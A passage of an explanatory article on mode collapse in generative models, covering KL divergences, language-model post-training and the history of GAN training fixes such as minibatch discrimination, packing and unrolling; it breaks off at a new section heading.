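# Mode collapse in generative models: its history from GANs to language models, and what the term means

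## Distributions, modes and the two ways a model can misfit them

Mode collapse is a fault of generative models, which train on examples to produce new images, text or molecules. A model with this fault produces only a small part of the variety it should, although each output may look good on its own. Writers first used the term for image generators. They now use it for language models too, and in several senses.

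*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) describes image generators that produce several pictures of the same dog from different angles. Any one picture might look realistic, and the repetition is visible only when the pictures are compared.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had language models write stories in four languages. On average across 19 models, a model gave its most frequent name to more than a fifth of its characters. Elara and Elias recurred in all four languages.

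Both cases concern a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible output so that the total is one. Statisticians treat the training examples as draws from an unknown distribution, such as one over all photographs. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative model as a neural network whose adjustable numbers define a second distribution, and training as the search for settings that bring this distribution close to the unknown one. The training procedure has to estimate the gap between the two from a finite set of examples. After training, the model can sample, which means drawing outputs at random according to the probabilities in the learned distribution.

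The target distribution is the one a model is meant to match. For an image generator, this is usually the distribution the training photographs were drawn from. For a chatbot, the target is much less clear. In the French stories, 16.6% of the characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the civil registry. But names in fiction don't have to follow the registry, and without a target, "too little variety" has no fixed meaning.

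A mode is a peak of a distribution. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, uses the word strictly, for the single most probable outcome, and points out that this outcome can be atypical. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most likely sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but that sequence comes up about once in 38,000 tries, and a typical sequence has around ten tails. Likewise, a language model almost never samples the most probable long text. Writers on mode collapse mostly use the word more loosely, for one distinct kind of output, such as a breed of dog, a plot or a way of solving an equation. The number of modes then depends on how outputs are divided into kinds, which is partly a matter of choice.

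Coverage is how much of the target's variety the model's samples include. It is a property of a collection of outputs and can't be judged from a single one. For example, a program that always returns the same stored real photograph produces flawless photographs but covers almost none of the target's variety. A judge who looks at one picture at a time cannot tell this program from a perfect model. Goodfellow makes a related point that a model can have good likelihood, meaning it gives high probability to real data, and still produce bad samples, or the reverse.

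Mozo Quesada and colleagues saw the same thing with human readers. Their new method of choosing names cut the chance of two characters sharing a name, across all of a model's stories, from 7.3% to 0.4%. Three readers (one of them the first author) then compared twelve pairs of stories, one story from each method, without knowing which was which. Asked which story's names felt more natural, the majority chose the new method in six pairs and the old one in two, with four ties, a split that chance could easily produce. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out a modest preference, but the eighteenfold drop in repetition made little difference to readers comparing two stories at a time.

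Variety also depends on whether the prompt is held fixed. Unconditional variety is the spread over everything a model produces, described by a distribution π(y) over outputs y. Conditional variety is the spread over repeated answers to one prompt x, described by π(y|x). A model that turns captions into pictures may draw a hundred different birds for a hundred captions but the same bird every time for any one of them. Goodfellow reports low variety in caption-to-image models, and adds that for such tasks the user may need only a small number of acceptable outputs.

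Low variety for one prompt is hard to distinguish from low variety across prompts when the prompts differ only in wording. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) lists several language models' answers to five phrasings of the request "Write a metaphor involving time", and the answers repeatedly mention rivers and currents. Whether this is low variety for one prompt or across five depends on whether the phrasings count as different prompts.

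### Measuring spread and mismatch

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The sum runs over all outputs x. Entropy is zero when one output is certain and reaches its maximum of log n when n outputs are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Entropy also relates the two kinds of variety through the identity H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y). The total entropy of a model's answers, H(Y), equals the average entropy within a prompt, H(Y|X), plus a term for how much the answers differ from prompt to prompt, I(X;Y). A chatbot with one fixed answer to each question has zero entropy within each prompt, but its total entropy may still be large because people ask it different things. Neither term can be negative, so a model with low total entropy also has low average entropy within a prompt.

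But entropy depends on the model alone. A model that emits random letters has plenty of it. To compare a model q with a target p, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

Forward KL: KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Reverse KL: KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Both are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. They differ in the weight in front of the logarithm. The forward direction weights each output by its probability in the target, so an output that is common in p and nearly absent from q adds a large term, which grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero. The reverse direction weights each output by its probability under the model. An output the model never produces therefore adds nothing, while one that it produces often and that is very rare in the target adds a large term.

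Suppose there are only three possible outputs. A and B are good and equally common in the target distribution, and C is junk. One model always produces A, while another spreads its probability evenly over all three.

| | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| One-mode model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
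| Spread model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

The spread model is much closer to the target by forward KL, and the one-mode model is much closer by reverse KL. Missing B adds 0.499 × log(0.499/0.01), about 1.95 nats, to the one-mode model's forward KL, though the A term offsets part of this. In its reverse KL, the B term has a weight of only 0.01 and comes to −0.04. The junk, C, matters most for the spread model, contributing 1.71 nats to its reverse KL and almost nothing to its forward KL. Which model is better depends on whether losing B is worse than producing C.

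The same weights determine how strongly training corrects a missing mode. Suppose the model computes its probabilities from one adjustable score per output. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the slope of each measure with respect to those scores. For forward KL, the slope is q(x) − p(x). For B in the one-mode model this is −0.489, so training pushes B's score up strongly. For reverse KL, the slope is q(x) times the amount by which log[q(x)/p(x)] exceeds its average under q, which for B is about −0.045. Training still pushes B's score up, but less than a tenth as strongly, because the model so rarely produces B.

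Textbooks call forward KL "mass-covering" (or "mode-covering") and reverse KL "mode-seeking". Goodfellow illustrates the labels with a target made of two bell curves and a model that can form only one. Minimising forward KL stretches the model's curve over both peaks and the low-probability region between them, while minimising reverse KL places it on either one of the peaks. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, calculates reverse KL exactly for a target made of non-overlapping components and a model that can only copy one of them. The result is −log of that component's share of the target. For a component with half the probability, this is 0.69 nats, regardless of how many components make up the other half.

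These labels apply when a model is too weak to match p exactly. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress that both measures reach their minimum at q = p if the model is flexible enough. In the example, a model that could assign any three probabilities would end at (0.499, 0.499, 0.002) under either measure if fully trained. Large neural networks are far more flexible than a single bell curve, so the textbook picture is an unreliable guide to how they behave.

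Even with a weak model, labels such as "mode-seeking" describe only a tendency. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) analyzes distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", and shows that when the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL and makes the student's output more spread out than the teacher's. This is the opposite of what "mode-seeking" suggests. In the paper's experiments with large language models, however, average entropy did not rise this way.

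### Language models and the stages of their training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing each result by their sum. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it, so the model defines a distribution over entire texts and the measures above apply to it. That distribution is too large to list, since Aboulalaâ estimates that there are roughly 10 to the power 470 possible texts of a hundred tokens.

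Temperature changes a model's token probabilities during sampling. The program divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values shift probability towards the most likely token, and higher values make the probabilities more equal. Raising the temperature can reduce sameness, but it can also make junk more likely. In the three-output example, T = 2 changes the one-mode model's probabilities from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to about (0.83, 0.08, 0.08). B and the junk gain equally because the model gave them the same probability.

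A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, usually from a vast and varied collection. Training makes the observed text as probable as possible, a method known as maximum likelihood. This is equivalent to minimizing forward KL, since KL(p||q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) − H(p) and H(p) does not depend on the model. Training therefore heavily penalizes a base model for leaving out anything in the collection. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner.

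Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on chosen example answers. The objective is still maximum likelihood, but the target is now the distribution of those answers, which can be far narrower than the text the base model learned from. A model may cover this target fully and still have lost much of what it could write before.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The language model is no longer trained to match a set of texts. The reward model usually scores each answer separately, so repeating an answer doesn't lower its score.

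Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it aims to increase the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, relative to that ratio in the starting model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with a check that a program can run, such as whether the final number in a maths problem is right or the code passes its tests. A correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, so all correct answers get the same reward, however common or unusual the method used to reach them.

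Most of these reinforcement-learning methods add a KL penalty, a quantity that grows as the model's distribution moves away from a reference, usually the model that training started from. Its main purpose is to preserve useful behaviour, such as fluent writing, while the reward changes the model. Practitioners often rely on it to prevent a loss of variety too, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A coefficient sets how strongly the penalty restrains the model, from not at all to allowing hardly any change. The full formula later became the basis for several explanations of narrow output. The penalty is usually the reverse KL, with the model in training as q and the reference as p. It therefore averages over answers that the model still gives, and an answer the model has stopped giving adds no term of its own.

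## 2014 to 2016: the "Helvetica scenario" becomes mode collapse

Maximum-likelihood training requires computing the probability that a model assigns to each training example. A language model computes it token by token, but for many image models of the early 2010s the calculation was intractable. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method that avoids this calculation by training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image from either the training set or the generator and estimates the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to assign high probabilities to real images and low probabilities to generated ones, and adjusts the generator to raise the probabilities assigned to its own images. The pair is called a generative adversarial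 network (GAN), and the term mode collapse comes from work on GANs.

Ian Goodfellow told Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that the idea for GANs came out of an argument at a going-away party in Montreal. Fellow students wanted to build a generator and check its output against statistics of a batch of images, such as the average brightness and the correlations between pairs and triplets of pixels. There were far too many triplets to process, so Goodfellow suggested that a second network learn which features to look at. The students objected that training one network was hard enough without training another in the inner loop. He tried it that night, and the first run produced recognisable handwritten digits in two minutes. He now calls the objection fair, and says the extra complexity is a large part of why other methods have overtaken GANs.

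The students' plan did have one advantage over the 2014 discriminator, which scores one image at a time. If a batch repeated a single image, no pixel would vary across the batch, so batch statistics would reveal the repetition.

### The game and its theorem

Write z for the random numbers, G(z) for the image that the generator makes from them, and D(x) for the discriminator's score on an image x. Real images follow a distribution p_data, and the generator's images follow a distribution p_g. One formula, the value function, defines the task of both networks:

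V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first E is an average over real images, and the second is an average over random inputs z. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it. Only the second term depends on the generator, so the generator learns about the real images only through the discriminator.

In each round of training, the program draws a small batch of real images and a batch of random inputs, and moves the discriminator's weights one small step in the direction that raises V. It may repeat this step several times before drawing new random inputs and moving the generator's weights one step in the direction that lowers V. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step per round, which required the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion every round would have taken too much computation and, on a finite set of images,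 led to overfitting.

Their theoretical results concern an ideal version of this game, in which the discriminator can take any value for each image, independently of the others. An image x then contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) finds the optimal discriminator by differentiating this expression with respect to D(x), which gives p_data(x)/D(x) − p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), and setting the result to zero.

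D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose that spaniels make up 30% of the real images and 10% of the generator's output, and that the generated spaniels are flawless. An optimal discriminator gives each spaniel a score of 0.75. If the two shares were swapped, the score would be 0.25. An optimal discriminator therefore gives a low score to any kind of image that the generator makes too often, however good each one looks.

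Putting D* into the value function leaves a cost that depends on the generator alone:

C(G) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. It averages the KL divergences from each distribution to an equal mixture of both. It is zero only when the distributions are the same, so the ideal game has a single optimum, at p_g = p_data. There, the objective equals −log 4, about −1.39, and the discriminator's score is 1/2 everywhere.

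A generator that lacks variety does worse in this game. If the data are half A and half B, and the generator always produces A, the discriminator's optimal scores are 1/3 for A and 1 for B. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.22 nats and the cost is −0.95. Since the ideal game penalises collapse, collapse must come from the ways actual training differs from the ideal game.

### Where the guarantee stops

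Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that p_g converges to p_data if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and p_g itself moves in small enough steps that lower the cost. The proof depends on the cost being convex in p_g, which means roughly that the cost function has a single valley.

In practice, training changes the generator's weights, not p_g directly. The average of two distributions is always another distribution, but averaging the weights of a network that draws A with those of a network that draws B may not give a network that draws each half the time, so the valley argument doesn't carry over to weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this gap and cited the excellent performance of such networks in practice as a reason to use them. In his 2016 tutorial, Goodfellow wrote that there was still no theoretical argument that GAN training should converge, and none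 that it should not.

Convergence can fail even when each player controls a single number. In an exercise in the tutorial, V = xy, and one player changes x to lower V while the other changes y to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both follow their slopes continuously, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so x² + y² stays constant and the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium forever. If they instead take simultaneous steps of a finite size η, they move farther away, because each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². Goodfellow described mode collapse as probably the most common harmful form of non-convergence in GANs.

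### The Helvetica passage

In the original 2014 GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues described the fault in a parenthesis about the method's disadvantages. They wrote that the discriminator must stay well synchronised with the generator, and in particular that training must not update the generator too much without updating the discriminator. Otherwise the generator may fall into "the Helvetica scenario", in which it "collapses too many values of z to the same value of x" and loses the diversity it needs to model the data. The paper's table of challenges repeats the point with the single word "Helvetica".

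"Generative Adversarial Nets" compares the problem of an outdated discriminator to one in Boltzmann machines, an older family of generative models. Training a Boltzmann machine raises the probability of the training examples and lowers the probability of samples drawn from the model's current distribution. These samples come from Markov chains, which turn one sample into another by repeated random changes. Restarting the chains at every learning step is slow, so the same "negative chains" keep running from one step to the next. If the model changes faster than the chains can follow, the samples reflect an earlier version of the model, and training lowers probabilities in the wrong places. Similarly, an outdated discriminator's scores reflect what the generator used to produce.

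The paper reports no case of the Helvetica scenario in its experiments, which used handwritten digits, faces and small photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues showed randomly drawn samples and estimated how probable held-out images were under the model, using a method that they said works poorly in high-dimensional spaces. They did not check which kinds of image were missing. One advantage they listed for GANs was the ability to represent "very sharp, even degenerate distributions", meaning distributions concentrated on very few outputs.

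The name "Helvetica scenario" is a joke that the paper doesn't explain. A blog post, *the helvetica scenario*, traces it to the pilot episode of *Look Around You*, a BBC parody of school science programmes whose first series appeared in 2002. The post is a weak source because it confuses the GAN fault with model collapse, the degradation of models trained on the output of other models. The attribution is still plausible, since the phrase is unusual and the programme came out twelve years before the paper, but a direct statement from the people who borrowed the phrase would be better evidence.

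### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

The 2014 warning rests on a short argument about training the generator while the discriminator is held fixed. Barnett (2018) proves the result in the dissertation *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* and reports that several papers had stated it without proof. Only the second term of V depends on the generator, and that term is the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over the inputs z. Each input contributes separately, so the average is lowest when every z leads to an image with the highest score that D gives to any image. If only one image has that score, the best generator produces only that image. If several images tie, the best generator may produce more than one of them but doesn't have to.

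Take a discriminator with D(A) = 0.60 and D(B) = 0.55, and let s be the share of inputs that the generator turns into A, with the rest becoming B. The generator's term is

s log 0.40 + (1 − s) log 0.45

This comes to −0.80 if all inputs give B, −0.86 for an even split and −0.92 if all give A. It is a straight line in s, so its lowest point is at one end, where all inputs give A. A smaller gap between the scores, such as 0.551 and 0.550, would make the line flatter, but the best generator would still produce only A.

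Even an optimal discriminator can give the scores in this example. Suppose A and B each make up half of the data, and the generator currently produces some of each along with some junk, as in the second row below. Then the optimal scores are exactly 0.60 and 0.55.

| | A | B | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Share of the generator's output | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
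| Optimal score | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Output after the best reply to these scores | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal score after that reply | 0.33 | 1 | undefined |

To match the data, the generator would have to turn the junk into A and B, adding about 17 percentage points to A and 9 to B. The scores contain this information, because D*/(1 − D*) equals p_data/p_g, which is 1.5 for A and 1.22 for B, so both are too rare, A more so. But the generator's loss doesn't use these ratios as targets. It only rewards higher scores, so the best reply is to produce only A. The scores are then out of date, because A has become too common and its optimal score has dropped to 0.33.

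Goodfellow describes the generator's training as a strange kind of reinforcement learning, in which each z is an episode whose reward doesn't depend on what the generator does with any other z. Later explanations of narrow output in language models describe a similar situation, but with a fixed reward model instead of the discriminator.

In actual training, each generator step changes the weights only slightly, in a direction that raises the scores of the current images, so the generator doesn't jump to the best reply. If every path from B to A passes through low-scoring junk, an image of kind B may just become a better B. The discriminator also changes between steps. After the collapse in the table, an updated discriminator would strongly favour B, and all of the generator's output could move there. Metz and colleagues saw this kind of cycling between modes in a 2016 experiment. Under this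 argument, the generator is pulled towards few outputs, but the effect depends on how far it moves before the discriminator is updated.

### Minimax and maximin

In the tutorial, Goodfellow recast the problem in terms of the order of minimization and maximization. The theorem is about the minimax game, min_G max_D V(D, G), whose only optimum is at p_g = p_data. In this game, each candidate generator is evaluated against the discriminator that is best against it, so a generator that always produces A is evaluated against a discriminator that gives A a low score.

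Reversing the order gives the maximin game, max_D min_G V(D, G). The discriminator moves first and the generator responds to a fixed target, as in the argument about scores of 0.60 and 0.55. Goodfellow suggested that mode collapse may arise because the two games have different solutions and training doesn't clearly favour either. He wrote that researchers hope training will behave like the minimax game, but that it often behaves like the maximin one. The program computes the generator's slope with the discriminator's weights held constant, so it ignores how the discriminator will respond. In 2016, Metz and colleagues proposed unrolled GANs, which include some of the discriminator's future steps in that calculation.

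A corollary in Barnett makes the difference between the games more precise. Against a fixed discriminator whose highest score is m, the best generator brings V down to E[log D(x)] + log(1 − m). No real image scores above m, so this is at most log m + log(1 − m), which is largest at m = 1/2, where it equals −log 4. The maximin game therefore ends at the same value as the minimax game, with a discriminator that scores every image 1/2. All generators do equally well against that discriminator, including one that repeats a single image, so the solution allows collapse but doesn't require it. The generator is pushed towards a single image when the discriminator still scores that image above all others.

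Goodfellow offered this account as an alternative to a popular explanation based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is somewhat closer to reverse KL than to forward KL, so it might be expected to sacrifice some modes for quality. Many researchers, at one time including Goodfellow, had credited it with the sharp images of GANs, and it was also common to blame it for mode collapse. He gave two reasons to doubt this explanation. GANs trained to minimise an approximation of forward KL still produced few modes. Generators also often produced fewer modes than they had the capacity for, whereas minimising reverse KL leads a model to cover as many modes as it can. He concluded that the training procedure was at fault. This is good evidence that the divergence is not the main cause, but weaker evidence for the maximin account, since other defects of training would fit it too.

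If the problem is an outdated discriminator, the obvious remedy is to train it to its optimum before each generator step, but Barnett points out that this conflicts with other advice. A discriminator that confidently rejects every generated image leaves the generator with almost no slope to follow. At a score of 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's logit is only 0.01 in size. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same score. This makes a strong discriminator easier to learn from, but it doesn't remove the pull towards one output, because log 0.60 is still greater than log 0.55.

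Goodfellow reported in 2016 that taking several discriminator steps per generator step did not usually bring a clear improvement, and he recommended one step for each. He made this recommendation even though he argued that it is fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator, since the discriminator's scores are only right when it is optimal. He was writing about GAN training in general and gave no separate result for mode collapse. But if too few discriminator steps fully explained mode collapse, a few extra ones should have helped noticeably.

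### How the new name spread

Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper uses forms of both words in "mode collapse" but does not combine them. The generator "collapses" values of z, and "modes" appears a few sentences later in a remark about Markov chains.

The number of people working on GANs grew quickly after Radford and colleagues released DCGAN, a design built from convolutional layers, in November 2015. Goodfellow told Bauman that this was when the method took off. Ghojogh and colleagues wrote in a 2021 survey that Radford and colleagues found that batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread, reduces mode collapse, but Radford and colleagues may not have used that term themselves. In 2016 Salimans and colleagues proposed minibatch discrimination as a remedy, Che and colleagues wrote of "missing modes", and Metz and colleagues published their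 work on unrolling.

In December 2016, Goodfellow's tutorial mainly used the term "mode collapse" and gave "the Helvetica scenario" as an alternative. He also used "mode dropping" once, when reporting the results of Metz and colleagues, and did not distinguish it from collapse. But "dropping" suggests a milder fault. Few people would say that a generator's output had collapsed if it left out one mode in ten.

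Nobody appears to have documented who first wrote "mode collapse". Ghojogh and colleagues cite Metz and colleagues for it, but they evidently cite useful discussions of a term rather than its first appearance. For "the Helvetica scenario", they cite the 2016 tutorial, though the phrase was in print two years earlier. By the end of 2016, the term was familiar enough that Goodfellow could call one explanation of mode collapse "commonly asserted".

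Its definition was less settled. In the 2014 passage, a generator collapses when it maps too many inputs to the same image to be able to model the data, so whether it has collapsed depends on the data. Goodfellow's definition in the tutorial omits this comparison and counts any generator that has learned to map several different values of z to the same output. Taken literally, this would include some perfect generators. If the data are half A and half B, a correct generator has to map half of its inputs to A.

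Goodfellow then separated complete collapse, which he called rare in practice, from partial collapse, which he called common. In partial collapse, the generator makes images that share colours or textures, or that show different views of the same dog. These images are different output points, so they don't meet his own definition. Counting them as a collapse requires judging that they are too similar, and he gave no threshold for that.

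## 2016 to 2018: competing explanations and repairs in GANs

Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, noted that writers used "mode collapse" for two faults without distinguishing them. In one, the generator leaves out part of the data, such as a model trained on animal pictures that never draws a lizard. In the other, it turns very different random inputs into the same picture of a lizard. Either fault can occur without the other. Lin and colleagues chose the missing-data meaning and defined it as follows. A generator with distribution Q shows (ε, δ)-mode collapse relative to data with distribution P if there is a set S of outputs for which

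P(S) ≥ δ and Q(S) ≤ ε, with ε smaller than δ.

If the data are half A and half B, a generator that produces only A shows (0, 0.5)-mode collapse, because B makes up half of the data and none of the output. The definition doesn't require a list of modes or a judgement about when two images are too similar, a question Goodfellow's account of partial collapse had left open. But every imperfect generator satisfies it for some ε and δ, so the definition measures how far a generator has collapsed but doesn't separate collapsed generators from healthy ones.

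Researchers disagreed more about the cause. Some blamed the discriminator's scoring of images one at a time. Others blamed the back-and-forth between the generator and discriminator during training, the divergence that the discriminator estimates, or the lack of a network that turns images back into random inputs. Each group proposed a matching repair, and much of the evidence for the explanations comes from how well the repairs worked.

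### Scoring images one at a time

The 2014 discriminator scores each image separately, so nothing pushes generated images apart, as Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) argued in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. When a generator is close to collapse, the discriminator's gradient points in a similar direction for many similar images, so they all move towards the single point that currently scores highest. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, but the images are now identical, so training moves them all together to another point. This cycle can continue forever.

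Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, tells the discriminator how close each image is to the others in its batch. It works in four steps:

1. An intermediate layer of the discriminator turns each image into a list of numbers, its features.
2. The program multiplies the features by a learned array of weights, which gives a small table for each image.
3. For each row of the table, it adds up the absolute differences from the same row of another image's table. It converts this distance d into a closeness e^(−d), which is 1 for identical rows and near 0 for very different ones.
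4. It sums the closeness over the batch, which gives one number per row, and appends these numbers to the image's features before the next layer.

The program does this separately for real and generated batches. In a batch of 100 identical images, each image's closeness to the other 99 adds up to 99 in every row. If the typical distance between images is 3, the sum is about 5. The discriminator can therefore reject repeated images even if each one is flawless. It still scores each image individually, but the score now also depends on the rest of the batch, so the generator can raise its scores by making its images less alike.

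Salimans and colleagues asked people to distinguish handwritten digits generated this way from real ones. They were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the digits were realistic, but little evidence of their variety.

The same paper proposed feature matching, which trains the generator to make the average features of its images equal to those of real images, rather than to maximise its score. This is close to the batch statistics that Goodfellow's fellow students had suggested in Montreal, except that the discriminator learns which features to use. Feature matching helped when ordinary training was unstable, but minibatch discrimination produced better-looking images.

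A simpler version followed in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). For each feature at each position in the image, the program computes the standard deviation across the batch. It then averages these values and gives the discriminator the average as one extra input, as *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) explains. The average is zero if every image in the batch is the same.

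Lin and colleagues simplified the idea differently, with a method they called packing. Their discriminator takes m images at once, either all real or all generated, and returns one score for the whole pack. Only its input layer has to grow. For black-and-white digits of 28 by 28 pixels, the input becomes 28 by 28 by m. The generator and the loss function stay the same.

They explained the benefit with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. Suppose the data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model with a gap never produces a number below 0.2 and spreads its output evenly over the rest. A tilted model covers the whole range, but with a density of 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Both are at a distance of 0.20 from the data, because the model with the gap misses a fifth of the data and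 the tilted model puts 0.30 of its output in the lower half, where the data have 0.50.

Pairs of numbers separate the two models. A pair of data points has a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of including a number below 0.2, and the model with the gap never produces such a pair, so its distance is now 0.36. For the tilted model, the largest difference is over pairs with at least one number in the lower half. The data produce such pairs with probability 0.75 and the model with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so its distance is only 0.24. The difference between the models grows with larger packs:

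| Numbers in a pack | Model with a gap | Tilted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Lin and colleagues proved that if two distributions are a distance τ apart on single draws, they are at most 1 − (1 − τ)^m apart on packs of m draws. The model with the gap reaches this limit exactly. More generally, they showed that for pairs of distributions with strong mode collapse, the distance on packs is near the upper end of its possible range.

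The example is less convincing for ordinary GANs, because their ideal discriminator measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), not total variation. The two models already differ in JSD on single draws, with 0.075 nats for the one with the gap and 0.021 for the tilted one. On pairs, the values are 0.145 and 0.041, so packing roughly doubles both penalties and leaves their ratio at about 3.5. Lin and colleagues said they used total variation because it shows the effect of packing more cleanly. Packing also penalizes added junk as much as missing data. If the data had the gap and the model filled it with junk, the total variation on pairs would still be 0.36, a symmetry they acknowledged.

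Their experiments were more encouraging. On a grid of 25 clusters of points, an ordinary GAN recovered 17.3 clusters on average over ten runs, compared with 23.8 for packs of two and 24.8 for packs of four. A packed discriminator has slightly more weights, but varying the number of weights about tenfold had little effect. Minibatch discrimination also recovered 23.8 clusters on the grid, but on a ring of eight clusters it recovered only 4.3, fewer than the ordinary GAN's 6.3.

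### Cycling around a ring

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, blamed mode collapse on the dynamics of training. They trained a small GAN on points drawn from eight bell curves arranged in a circle. The generator put almost all its output on one curve at a time and moved around the circle without settling, as expected from the argument about the best reply to a fixed discriminator. Metz and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors, in which players who keep adjusting to each other's last move may never settle on a strategy.

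Their repair, unrolling, lets the generator's update take account of the discriminator's next few steps. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program copies the discriminator and trains the copy for K steps against the current generator.
2. It computes the value function with the trained copy.
3. It works out how this value depends on the generator's weights, including the effect of those weights on the K training steps.
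4. It updates the generator, throws the copy away, and gives the real discriminator one ordinary step.

Write f for the value function, θ_G for the generator's weights and θ_K for the copy's weights after K steps. The slope that the generator follows has two terms:

df/dθ_G = ∂f/∂θ_G + (∂f/∂θ_K)(dθ_K/dθ_G)

The term ∂f/∂θ_G measures the effect of changing the images while the scores stay fixed. Ordinary GAN training uses only this term, and Metz and colleagues described each such step as a partial collapse towards a single point. The remaining term accounts for how the discriminator reacts. If the generator concentrates its output on one image, the copy learns to give that image a lower score, so concentrating no longer looks like an improvement.

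Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested in 2014 that the discriminator take several steps before each generator step. This updates the scores but, unlike unrolling, leaves out the reaction term. That term also disappears if the copy reaches its optimum, because ∂f/∂θ_K is zero there. So the ordinary slope is correct when the discriminator is fully trained, and unrolling is useful because real discriminators are not fully trained.

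The reaction term can stop the cycling in the xy game from Goodfellow's tutorial, where ordinary steps carry the players away from the equilibrium. Suppose the player who changes x to lower xy anticipates one step of size η by the opponent, from y to y + ηx. The player then tries to lower x(y + ηx), whose slope with respect to x is y + 2ηx instead of y. The extra 2ηx pulls x towards zero. In the long run, the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − η² per step (for η below 1), so the players spiral into it.

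On the ring, a GAN with ten unrolling steps quickly spread its samples over all eight bell curves and kept them there. Metz and colleagues also trained a generator that draws handwritten digits column by column. It cycled through digit-like blobs under ordinary training, but with 20 unrolling steps it appeared to cover the whole range of digits.

They then trained models on small colour photographs with 0 (an ordinary GAN), 1, 5 or 10 unrolling steps. The samples looked about equally good and varied. But for each of 1,280 training photographs, they also searched each model's inputs for the one that produced the closest match. The ten-step model had the best match for 61% of the photographs, and the ordinary GAN for fewer than 1%.

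More unrolling did not always help. In a test with randomly coloured digits, one unrolling step made the distribution of colours less accurate than no unrolling for each of the three network sizes, while five steps made it more accurate. Metz and colleagues suspected that a single step introduces oscillations. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of steps.

These results don't isolate the dynamics as the cause. Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small, and Metz and colleagues believed that unrolling effectively gives it more capacity. A weak discriminator could therefore be part of the problem. Lin and colleagues also trained an ordinary GAN on a similar ring, and it covered most of the clusters, so the cycling depends on the set-up.

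### The choice of divergence

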